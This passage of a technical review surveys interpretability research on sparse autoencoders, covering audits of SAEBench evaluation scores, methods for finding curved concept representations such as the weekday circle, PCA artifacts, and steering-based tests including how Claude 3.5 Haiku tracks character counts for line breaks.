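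The control's result also depends on the simulator's settings. When features fired more often or varied more in strength, sparse probing's correlation with MCC on untracked features rose to about 0.7. Chanin attributes the rise to classifiers inferring an untracked feature from latents for other features that tend to fire with it.

### The best score and what it misses

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six scores and attributes this to its larger number of datasets and its cross-validation. If the noise in each dataset were independent, averaging over 113 datasets instead of 5 would by itself reduce the noise by a factor of √(113/5), or about 4.8. The audit did not test the two improvements separately. The artificial tasks were modelled on ordinary sparse probing, so the evidence that sae-probes tracks true recovery is indirect.

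In another control, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same inputs but had another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790. All three depend only on when latents fire, so they cannot detect that the directions are wrong. RAVEL, however, fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Testing whether an SAE has found the right directions therefore requires another score alongside sae-probes.

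An SAE with random weights and the same average number of active latents still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, far above the 0.5 of guessing.

### How far the audit's results extend

The first test covered SAEs for Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama models, and the pattern of noise was similar across them. The training test and the shuffled decoder test used only Gemma-2-2B. The comparison with known recovery used one family of simulators, in which every feature is a straight direction. When Chanin changed the simulator's settings, the correlation between SCR (with ten latents removed) and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These correlations are imprecise because each changed version had only five trained SAEs. Automated interpretability and RAVEL could not be compared with ground truth because they require real text and a real language model.

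The audit also weakens the evidence for one of SAEBench's main findings, that Matryoshka SAEs are much better than other types at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues based this finding partly on SCR and TPP. It still has other support, because Matryoshka SAEs also did best on RAVEL, on sparse probing and on a test for absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on some words that start with S because more specific latents activate instead.

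### Evaluation since the audit

Some researchers still use the two rejected scores. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses both, and *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses TPP with three seeds and confidence intervals. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped SCR for image models because those models did not seem to learn the spurious correlation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) applies a different evaluation framework to 252 SAEs from SAEBench.

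In Chanin's test, automated interpretability scores had little noise when averaged over 1,000 latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined the scores of individual latents. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. In the type of test closest to SAEBench's, the average score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. But when they changed only the draw of passages, stable differences between latents accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in scores on that model and 7 per cent on a larger one. The ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who studies only the "most interpretable" latents may therefore be studying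 an almost random selection.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before comparing SAEs. They add that passing this check would not show that the score measures interpretability.

Another common measure of a latent's importance is how much the model's prediction of the next word changes when the latent is switched off. Researchers usually measure this at the word where the latent fires most strongly, but that word can differ between SAEs, a problem Noël (2026) identified in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. Noël trained six SAEs from the same initial weights, so that their latents corresponded. On Gemma-2-2B, only 14 per cent of latents fired most strongly at the same word in two SAEs.

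When Noël measured each SAE at its own preferred words, 7.6 per cent of the variation in the latents' effects appeared to come from differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents. This share fell to about zero when Noël measured all six SAEs at the same words. Noël retracted an earlier version's conclusion, based on the first kind of measurement, that causal importance is not a property of a latent.

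## Finding curved representations without labels

The simulators and scores described so far mostly assume that each feature is a straight direction. Some concepts do not fit on a line, and an SAE can reconstruct the activations well without any single latent corresponding to such a concept. To find the concept without labels, researchers have to work out which latents represent it together.

### The circle of weekdays

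Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in order around circles. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and dog breeds are an example of parts that never occur together. A circle cannot be split in either way. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.8, its second must be 0.6 or −0.6, so the coordinates are not independent. Both coordinates are also non-zero almost everywhere on the circle, so they do occur together. This is true however the axes are rotated, because a circle looks the same from every angle.

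Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in GPT-2 by sorting SAE latents into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. They reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and scored how hard each cloud of points was to split. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already spotted by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When they combined the scores differently, the months cluster fell to 105th. They found few other interpretable shapes, and could not tell whether the models contain few such shapes or the method misses them.

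*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that even the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous curve.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues model an activation x as a sum of points from a small set S of manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ, where i runs over S and mᵢ is a point on manifold i.

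They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. In a sentence about a warm Tuesday, for example, one point might come from the weekday circle and another from a curve for temperature. An ordinary straight feature is the special case in which the manifold is a ray. They use this description as a working assumption and do not claim that real networks fit it exactly.

A single angle gives a position on a circle, but the circle itself lies in a two-dimensional plane. The dimension of this surrounding subspace determines how many latents a dictionary needs. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways of representing a manifold:

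- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace, and the same latents fire for every point. Their coefficients give the position on the manifold.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, so one might fire only for Monday and another only for Tuesday.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches fire together, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

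The reconstruction can be accurate in all three cases. Only under capture does a compact set of latents correspond to the concept.

### When a few latents can hold a whole curve

Bhalla and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, k of the dictionary's latents span that subspace, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error. If the absolute cosine similarity between every two latents in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), an idealised decoder can reconstruct the manifold from those k latents with an error of about the same size. This limit is one third for a circle (k = 2) and one fifth for a sphere (k = 3).

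These conditions are strict. Seven latents spaced evenly around a circle violate the first, because neighbouring latents have a similarity of 0.62. In Korznikov and colleagues' simulator, the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is also above one third, so even a perfect dictionary of those features would fail the condition for circles.

The decoder is idealised because it uses the SAE's dictionary but replaces its encoder with a form of matching pursuit, which can give latents negative coefficients. Most SAEs allow only positive ones. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity* that allowing only positive coefficients restricts a group of latents to a cone within its subspace. For instance, latents pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can produce (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). With positive coefficients, it takes at least three latents to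 reach every point on a circle around zero.

The theorem also assumes that the right latents exist, and training may not produce them. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) proves that if an SAE reconstructs a manifold well but can activate no more latents than the manifold's local dimension, some neighbouring points must activate different latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of latents needed for a given reconstruction error. For a two-dimensional feature with one active latent at a time, this number grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the permitted error. On a circle of radius 1, keeping every error below 0.1 requires 32 latents with positive coefficients, and keeping every error below 0.01 requires 315. If two could be active at once, three latents would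 reproduce the circle exactly.

Training still favours splitting when more latents are allowed to be active. Dalili and Mahdavi show that an L1 penalty favours extra latents even when the dictionary already spans the subspace. One latent pointing in the direction of an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two perpendicular latents that add up to it, as in the earlier example of two merged features.

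### A benchmark with 48 known shapes

To test these ideas, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six variants of each, rescaled all 48 to the same overall size, and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four variants plus a small amount of noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active.

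The main score is restricted explained variance. It is computed for each instance by picking the n latents whose directions best fit the instance's true contribution, setting all other coefficients to zero, and measuring how much of the contribution's variance the n latents explain. A score close to 1 when n equals the dimension of the instance's subspace indicates that the latents capture the instance.

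The score was highest when about four latents could be active, and fell on either side. With fewer, the SAE used the same latents for unrelated shapes. With many more, it showed dilution. Even the SAE with the best score may not fully capture the shapes. Their subspaces have an average of about 2.6 dimensions, so four shapes together need ten or eleven latents, more than an SAE limited to four can activate. The score also has a ceiling. Two latents with positive coefficients cover at most half of the plane, so they can explain at most 75 per cent of the variance of a circle around zero.

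### Grouping latents by when they fire

Without ground truth, a researcher does not know which latents belong to the same manifold. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that direction is a poor guide. Two latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular, as unrelated latents often are. If seven latents split the weekday circle, one for each day, the Monday and Thursday latents have a cosine similarity of −0.90. Clustering by direction can still link them through a chain of similar neighbours, which is probably how Engels and colleagues found the weekdays.

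Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they fire, using the Ising model, which comes from physics. Each latent i has a value sᵢ of +1 if it fires and −1 if it does not. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if i and j fire together more than the other latents would predict, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the others are known. Ordinary correlation does not make this last distinction. If latents A and C both tend to fire with B, they will usually correlate even if they have no direct connection.

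Capture produces positive couplings within a group, and shattering produces negative ones. The grouping algorithm uses only the size of a coupling, not its sign, so it can group the Monday and Thursday latents because they never fire together. Dilution produces a mixture of signs, which makes groups harder to find. Latents for French text and Python code may also never fire together, even though they aren't values of the same variable, so the researchers then check whether each group's coefficients have a low-dimensional structure.

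On the artificial activations, the couplings matched the true shapes most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents could be active. This is more than the four that gave the best restricted explained variance, and closer to the number needed for full capture.

### Diluted manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, using labelled texts for nine concepts, including age, temperature, colour, weekday and year. Averaged over concepts and types of SAE, the restricted explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

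Representations of years lie on a helix, but most SAEs had latents that fired on years with the same last digit, along with latents for particular decades. A researcher could correctly describe one of these latents as "years ending in 7" without ever noticing the helix.

### How well the label-free step is supported

The evidence for Ising grouping relied heavily on labels. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents on three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). They used labels to choose the three best latents for each manifold, then checked whether each measure grouped the right latents together. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed.

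Nine latents form only 36 pairs, and in nine of them both latents belong to the same manifold. Labels had also been used to choose the nine latents, which is much of the task, since the SAE used for the label-free search had 32,768. The simpler measure also did well, so the comparison is not evidence that the Ising model is necessary.

The full search is a better test. Without labels, it found separate groups for temperature, colour and political leaning. To calculate a success rate, researchers would also have to count the known manifolds it missed and the groups that correspond to no concept. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping latents after training as "a workaround, not a solution".

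The search also found a manifold that nobody had labelled. The researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, meaning the amount of measurement error or imprecision in a scientific text, and present it as an example of the method generating hypotheses.

Confirming this discovery would require new texts whose imprecision is known. Researchers could write "5 ± 0.1 metres", "5 ± 0.5 metres" and "5 ± 2 metres" into otherwise identical sentences and check whether the position along the curve follows the size of the error. The position should also respond to phrases such as "somewhere around five metres", and stay the same when the numbers change but the error does not. If it fails these checks, the curve may encode something simpler, such as how many numerals a text contains. SAEs trained with other random seeds should lead to the same curve. As a negative control, researchers could shuffle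 each latent's firings across texts; the search should then find no such group. If the curve passed these tests, steering the model along it could help show whether the model uses it.

### Do manifolds explain unstable dictionaries?

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different random seeds share few latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds may be one reason, because many different sets of latents can represent the same curve equally well. Two training runs could therefore produce different latents even if both represent the curve accurately.

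Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle with seven evenly spaced latents, but one set is rotated by half a step. Each latent still has a similarity of 0.90 with its nearest counterpart, well above the cutoff of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. But if one SAE uses seven latents and the other twelve, one-to-one matching leaves five without a counterpart on the circle. This suggests that, for circles, differences in the number of latents would explain more of the mismatch than differences in their position. Both kinds of difference can be larger on higher-dimensional manifolds.

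As evidence, Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types. The directions of their latents aligned only weakly, but their coefficients aligned strongly on points from a particular manifold. This fits the explanation, but any SAEs that reconstruct the same activations well must preserve much of the same geometry, so some agreement was inevitable. The comparison also does not show what share of the unmatched latents in Paulo and Belrose's experiment belong to manifolds.

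### Dictionaries built from subspaces

Several newer methods learn groups of directions from the start. Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into small blocks, often of three directions each. In two of the three versions, only the blocks with the largest overall contributions stay active. Within an active block, each coefficient can take any value, positive or negative, so a single block can represent a whole circle.

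On artificial mixtures of shapes, the best-matching block explained an average of 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. MFA, which also uses multi-dimensional units, explained only 38 per cent because it assumes that each activation comes from one unit rather than a sum of several. When Fel and colleagues let MFA sum several units, the figure rose to 88 per cent. These tests favour block-sparse methods because the artificial data satisfy the assumption behind them.

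Fel and colleagues could also check their results independently on a real network, because researchers had known since 2020 that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. When Fel and colleagues showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation, one block stayed active throughout, and its contribution traced a closed loop. Their tests on real networks covered only image models, so the result may not carry over to language models.

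Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the method on 128 artificial features, half of them straight and half curved. They also tried two ways of grouping an SAE's latents after training. The table gives the average share of a feature's variance that each method recovered:

| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
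|---|---|---|
| SAE, no grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by PCA-based method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping after training did worse when features tended to occur together, because these methods can mistake two concepts that often appear in the same input for parts of one manifold. Such concepts are common in real text. Jerpelea and Ananthram did not include the Ising method in this comparison, but they report trying a similar analysis on SAEs for image models "without great success".

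The block-sparse featurizer often split a curved feature between two blocks, and which features it split varied with the random seed. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so the featurizer could recover all of them. A new rule for choosing between overlapping blocks raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

For language models, Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method that also adjusts the number of dimensions in each group. In Mistral 7B, one group represented all the months as a ring in calendar order, while an ordinary SAE spread them over many latents. On GPT-2, the method reduced the absorption of general latents by more specific ones, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The months are a useful check because their order is known, but they were already the standard example of a circular feature.

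### Other ways to find the subspaces

*Priors in Time* proposes a method that splits each activation into a part that the preceding text predicts and a part that is new. Lubana and colleagues checked it on texts with known structure, including stories divided into events and sentences that mislead readers about their grammar. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) looks for groups of latents that interact strongly in the autoencoder's weights, then projects the inputs that most activate each group onto its subspace to reveal its shape. Because the groups depend only on the weights, concepts that often occur together in the analysis texts cannot directly distort the grouping, though their co-occurrence in the training data could still have influenced the weights.

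*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from the idea that a variable can take only one value at a time. A sentence's subject, for example, cannot be both Alice and Bob. If a subspace contains just one variable, activations with the same value should lie close together in it. The method therefore rotates the activation space and divides it so that each activation has a near neighbour within every subspace. It merges subspaces that still share too much information.

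They first confirmed that the method could find known groups of features in a toy model. They then tested it on circuits in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had traced. In each test, they changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous word, and swapped the activations in one subspace at a time. If the method has isolated that information, a single subspace should produce most of the effect. They measured this concentration with a score that is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when one subspace produces the whole effect. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of the five baselines and 0.21 for random subspaces.

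Unlike most of the other methods, this check uses independent knowledge about a real language model. It covers only information that researchers had already traced, so it does not show whether the remaining subspaces also correspond to variables the model uses.

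## Checking that a recovered curve is real and that the model uses it

A curve recovered from a model's activations may be an artifact of the analysis, and even if it is real, the model may not use it. Neuroscientists have long had to deal with false curves, because they often summarise recordings from many neurons with principal component analysis (PCA), which can produce them.

### Waves from data that are merely smooth

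*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that PCA produces wave-like components when signals change smoothly over time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in the data oscillates. This happens because a few slow waves can reproduce most of the variation in anything smooth. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses this result.

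A random walk shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a point in a space with thousands of dimensions takes 150 small steps, each in a random direction. The path has no structure except that successive points are close together. Yet the points' positions along the k-th principal component are close to a multiple of cos(kπt), where t runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end. That component accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three account for about 61, 15 and 7 per cent.

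Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which looks like a horseshoe. Average activations for the years of the 20th century would give the same shape if their only structure were that nearby years have similar activations. Engels and colleagues found a U shape for these years. The order of the years in such a plot is real, but the bend may only reflect the similarity between nearby years.

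Small differences in timing have a similar effect. In an example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i scales it by aᵢ and shifts it by a short time τᵢ. Its response is

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

There is only one signal, but PCA finds a component shaped like the bell and another shaped like its slope, which is positive before the peak and negative after it. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* includes a simulation of six such neurons, in which the first two components trace a horseshoe.

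### Surrogate data with the same smoothness

Researchers can test whether smoothness explains a curve by comparing the real data with surrogate data that are equally smooth but otherwise random. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses Elsayed and Cunningham's procedure, which generates many artificial datasets whose means and correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions match the real ones. The researchers run the same analysis on all of them. If the pattern is no stronger in the real data than in the surrogates, the matched means and correlations are enough to explain it.

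Ordinary shuffling is a poor substitute. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that shuffling across time preserves the data's dimensionality but not their smoothness, while shuffling across task conditions does the reverse. A curve that comes from smoothness will therefore easily pass a test against time-shuffled data.

*The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* reports a component of brain activity that was nearly the same for every type of movement. To test this finding, the researchers replaced each neuron's responses with random surrogates containing the same mixture of frequencies, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of six datasets. The share of a component's variance common to all movements reached 98 per cent in the real data but never exceeded 18 per cent in the surrogates. Because these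 surrogates looked like filtered noise, the researchers added other controls with more realistic responses.

A curve can also fail the test because there is too little data. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found that rotating patterns in neural activity were significant compared with surrogate data, but not after the number of neurons was cut to match the much smaller number of muscle signals. Tests on language models could have the same problem, since a curve through the days of the week has only seven points, each the average activation for one day.

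### Proposing a shape and shuffling the labels

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proposed shape instead of looking for one in a PCA plot. The researcher expresses the shape as a set of distances between labels. On a circle of radius 1, for example, 1 January is 0.53 from 1 December and 2.00 from 1 July. On a line of length 1, those distances are 0.92 and 0.50.

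Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) places the labels at positions that match these distances, then fits a linear projection from the activations to those positions. It scores the projection on examples that it did not use for fitting. If W is the projection, xᵢ is an activation and dᵢⱼ is the proposed distance between examples i and j, the error, called stress, is

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

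The paper reports −log S, so higher is better.

Tiblias and colleagues used prompts about three people. For example, they gave the date on which each person took a bus and asked who took it first. They compared seven shapes using repeated cross-validation. A circle fitted calendar dates best, and a line with logarithmic spacing fitted durations best. When they asked who had done something in a particular season, the dates formed clusters instead.

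They then shuffled the labels and refitted the best shape, which should make the score collapse. For two of the models, the scores were:

| Variable and shape | Llama-3.2-3B, real labels | Llama-3.2-3B, shuffled | Qwen2.5-3B, real labels | Qwen2.5-3B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date, circle | 1.93 | 1.00 | 2.93 | 0.86 |
| Season, clusters | 5.51 | 1.00 | 8.16 | 0.96 |
| Duration, logarithmic line | 3.00 | 0.51 | 2.60 | 0.52 |
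| Frequency, logarithmic line | 3.41 | 0.52 | 3.65 | 0.50 |
| Time of day, circle | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

The shuffled scores are above zero because even randomly scattered points can be about the right distance apart on average. Most scores fell sharply when the labels were shuffled, so the projections were not just fitting noise. The exception was time of day, for which a circle ranked first among the seven shapes in both models but fitted the real labels hardly better than shuffled ones. Without the shuffled control, a researcher might have concluded from the ranking that the models represent time of day as a circle, even though all seven shapes fitted poorly.

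Shuffling the labels does not show which shape is right. It destroys all relation between labels and activations, including smoothness, so any shape that keeps similar dates together should beat the shuffled baseline. In another test on dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 2.27, a semicircle 2.15 and a straight line 1.85. Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 resampled versions of the data to separate such close scores reliably. When the labels had only two values, warm and cold months, nearly every shape scored the same. Tiblias and colleagues also caution that their frequency labels were logarithmically spaced, which may have produced the logarithmic shape.

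The control also needs labels, so researchers could not have applied it directly to the curve for epistemic uncertainty that Bhalla and colleagues found by Ising grouping.

### From a good fit to a causal role

A well-formed shape is weak evidence that a model uses it. Tiblias and colleagues found clear shapes even in models that answered the questions no better than chance. Only the instruction-tuned Llama models beat chance. Among these, better-fitting shapes were associated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.51), but fit and accuracy were not related across the three models in the main analysis.

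They therefore added random noise to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the word that completes each date or time. Noise in the subspace found by SMDS lowered accuracy even when it had only two dimensions, whereas noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until they had about 100. The SMDS subspace evidently contains information that the model uses, but noise would disrupt a line or a set of clusters as well as a circle, so the experiment is not evidence that the shape itself matters. Random directions are also a weak control. A stronger control would add noise to directions along which the activations vary as much but which encode something irrelevant to the question.

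### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces what a model does with a curve. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens (words or parts of words) without their lengths. To predict a break, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. In the paper's main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

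The researchers first looked for these variables with probes and activation swaps, but made little progress. They had not realised that the model represents line width separately from the current count, and only at line breaks. A linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, but this did not mean that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The researchers got their clue from a dictionary of 10 million features, which a relative of the sparse autoencoder had learned without labels. One feature fired when the line had about 35 to 55 characters, and another at about 45 to 65. The role of these features was not obvious from the passages that activated them, but it became clear when the researchers ran the model on text wrapped at known widths. They found ten features that together covered the range of counts. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, a follow-up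 on other models, also reports that automatic descriptions often miss what such features do in counting. The initial discovery therefore needed no labels, but the researchers needed known counts to interpret it.

They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a helix-like curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. Six components would capture about 91 per cent of the variance of the random walk described earlier, so this percentage is not remarkable by itself.

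The similarities between counts are better evidence that the curve is more than a smooth path. Nearby counts have similar directions, more distant ones have negative similarity, and still more distant ones have positive similarity again. In a random walk, the similarity to a given point does not become positive again once it has turned negative. Gurnee and colleagues explain the pattern as the model's compromise between distinguishing neighbouring counts and using only a few dimensions. The best way to fit many distinct directions into so few dimensions makes the curve ripple. The mathematics is closely related to that of phantom waves, but these ripples come from compression in the model rather than in the researcher's plot.

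### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activations' components in the curve's subspace at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. They caution that such a subspace may also contain unrelated features in superposition, but consider this less likely here because the counting subspace is active on most tokens.

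In a more precise test, they replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for another count c, the new activation is

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They made this change at three early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent. Changing only the part within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. For example, a count of 30 would leave 20 characters, so "aluminum" would fit.

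They also traced how later parts of the model read the curve. Certain attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones, rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is therefore strongest when the line of text is almost full. A random head in the same layer did not line them up like this. The match can peak at a particular difference because the numbers are stored along curves. If the model stored both along straight lines, the comparison would multiply them, and the result would keep growing as the line of text filled up.

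A single head cannot reliably distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar for both. Several heads with different offsets can do so together, and after finding one, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary had a 91 per cent chance of ranking a random place with a line break above a random place without one.

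This is much stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy after adding noise, because it explains why the model would need a curve. The researchers don't explain some parts, such as how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

### Sampling points from a recovered shape

Other studies test a recovered shape by steering the model with it. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, report steering between concept centroids, the average activations for different values of a concept. Even if steering works at the centroids, the rest of the shape may still be wrong.

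*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests whole shapes by sampling from them. It compares ten methods on four models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The activations come from sentences that end in an example of the concept, such as a particular animal or country, with the last word removed. Each method either recovers a shape from these activations or selects one from a model of activations in general.

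The researchers then draw random points from the shape. For each point s, they replace the model's activation h, while it answers an unrelated prompt, with

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

The strength α shrinks as the answer continues, to keep the text fluent. The shape is judged on exclusivity, meaning that its points produce only the intended concept, and completeness, meaning that they cover the concept's full range. For example, a shape for animals is not exclusive if it sometimes produces furniture, and it is exclusive but incomplete if it produces only dogs.

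The evaluation uses the three ratings from AxBench (concept, fluency and following the prompt) and adds a diversity score, also from 0 to 2, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over examples and categories. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four. A method with three perfect scores and a diversity of 0.5 gets 4/(½ + ½ + ½ + 2), or about 1.14.

### Location, curvature and prompting

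Subspaces did better than single directions, mainly because of where they were centred. A linear subspace must pass through the origin of activation space, whereas an affine subspace can lie anywhere. Suppose the activations for animals are close to (10, 0) and differ only vertically. The vertical line through the origin has the right direction but is far from these activations. Adding an offset of (10, 0) moves the line to where they lie.

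The researchers used the concept's average activation as the offset. On Gemma-3-1B, the best affine method scored 1.59. Sampling in random directions around the same average scored 1.39, more than the best single direction (1.04) or a set of directions from a sparse autoencoder (0.99). Random directions did substantially worse on the other three models, so the recovered directions mattered more there.

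These results support label-free discovery less strongly than they may seem to. PCA and factor analysis needed no labels for individual animals, but they were given only activations collected for animals, and their offset came from the same data. The sparse autoencoder had been trained on general text, but its points were centred on the origin, so its low score may reflect the missing offset as much as poor directions.

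For days of the week, the researchers also fitted a spline, a smooth curve, through the centroids. The overall scores include:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Curve through all the days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

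The curve beat every other method on Gemma-3-27B, but all five affine methods beat it on Llama. It also needs values with a known order, so the researchers could not apply it to animals or countries. No method consistently did better than asking for the concept in the prompt, although prompting was weak on the small Gemma-3-1B.

Many samples produced examples absent from the training data. On Gemma-3-1B, factor analysis led to an average of 72 unseen animals. Appapogu and colleagues take this as a sign that the recovered shapes generalise. However, the model can already name many animals, so a point that merely makes it mention some animal could also produce unseen ones.

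### Whether successful steering reveals the model's own variable

Steering shows that a change to the activations can cause a behaviour. The model may normally produce that behaviour in another way.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. On ordinary text, a is +1 for weekdays and −1 for weekends, but later layers don't use it. Coordinate b is always 0 on ordinary text, but setting it to a positive value makes later layers produce the names of weekdays, and setting it to a negative value makes them produce "Saturday" or "Sunday". The model normally selects between these words using information stored elsewhere.

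A researcher proposes the direction (1, 1). It separates weekdays from weekends perfectly because of coordinate a, and pushing activations along it changes the output because of coordinate b. The direction passes both reading and steering tests, even though the model normally uses neither coordinate to choose the word.

Replacing the whole average activation would expose the error. The average is (1, 0) for weekdays and (−1, 0) for weekends, so exchanging them changes only a and has no effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues met this stricter standard. They replaced whole averages as well as the part in the six-dimensional subspace, which contains only directions along which the averages for real text differ.

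MAxBench provides weaker evidence about a model's own variables. The researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on a separate set of prompts, and some sampled points may be unlike any activation the model produces by itself. They also collected the activations just before the concept word, so a point from the "animal" shape may prompt the model to name an animal next without being what the model uses to recognise animals in a text. Random directions also steered Gemma-3-1B successfully, so good steering doesn't prove that a method has found the right geometry.

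Researchers can avoid these problems by changing the text instead of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some attention heads involved in counting, which normally attend to the previous line break, sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. These characters mark positions in records of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from them. They reasoned that "@@" in ordinary prose might therefore disrupt the count, and inserting it into the "aluminum" example did disrupt the prediction of a line break.

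They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. The original probability of a line break was 0.79, and most strings changed it only moderately. A few, mostly ones that occur in code, disrupted the prediction substantially, and strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to have larger effects. Because the model computed all its own activations in this test, the result is good evidence that it normally relies on these heads to count.

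## Language models trained to hold a known secret

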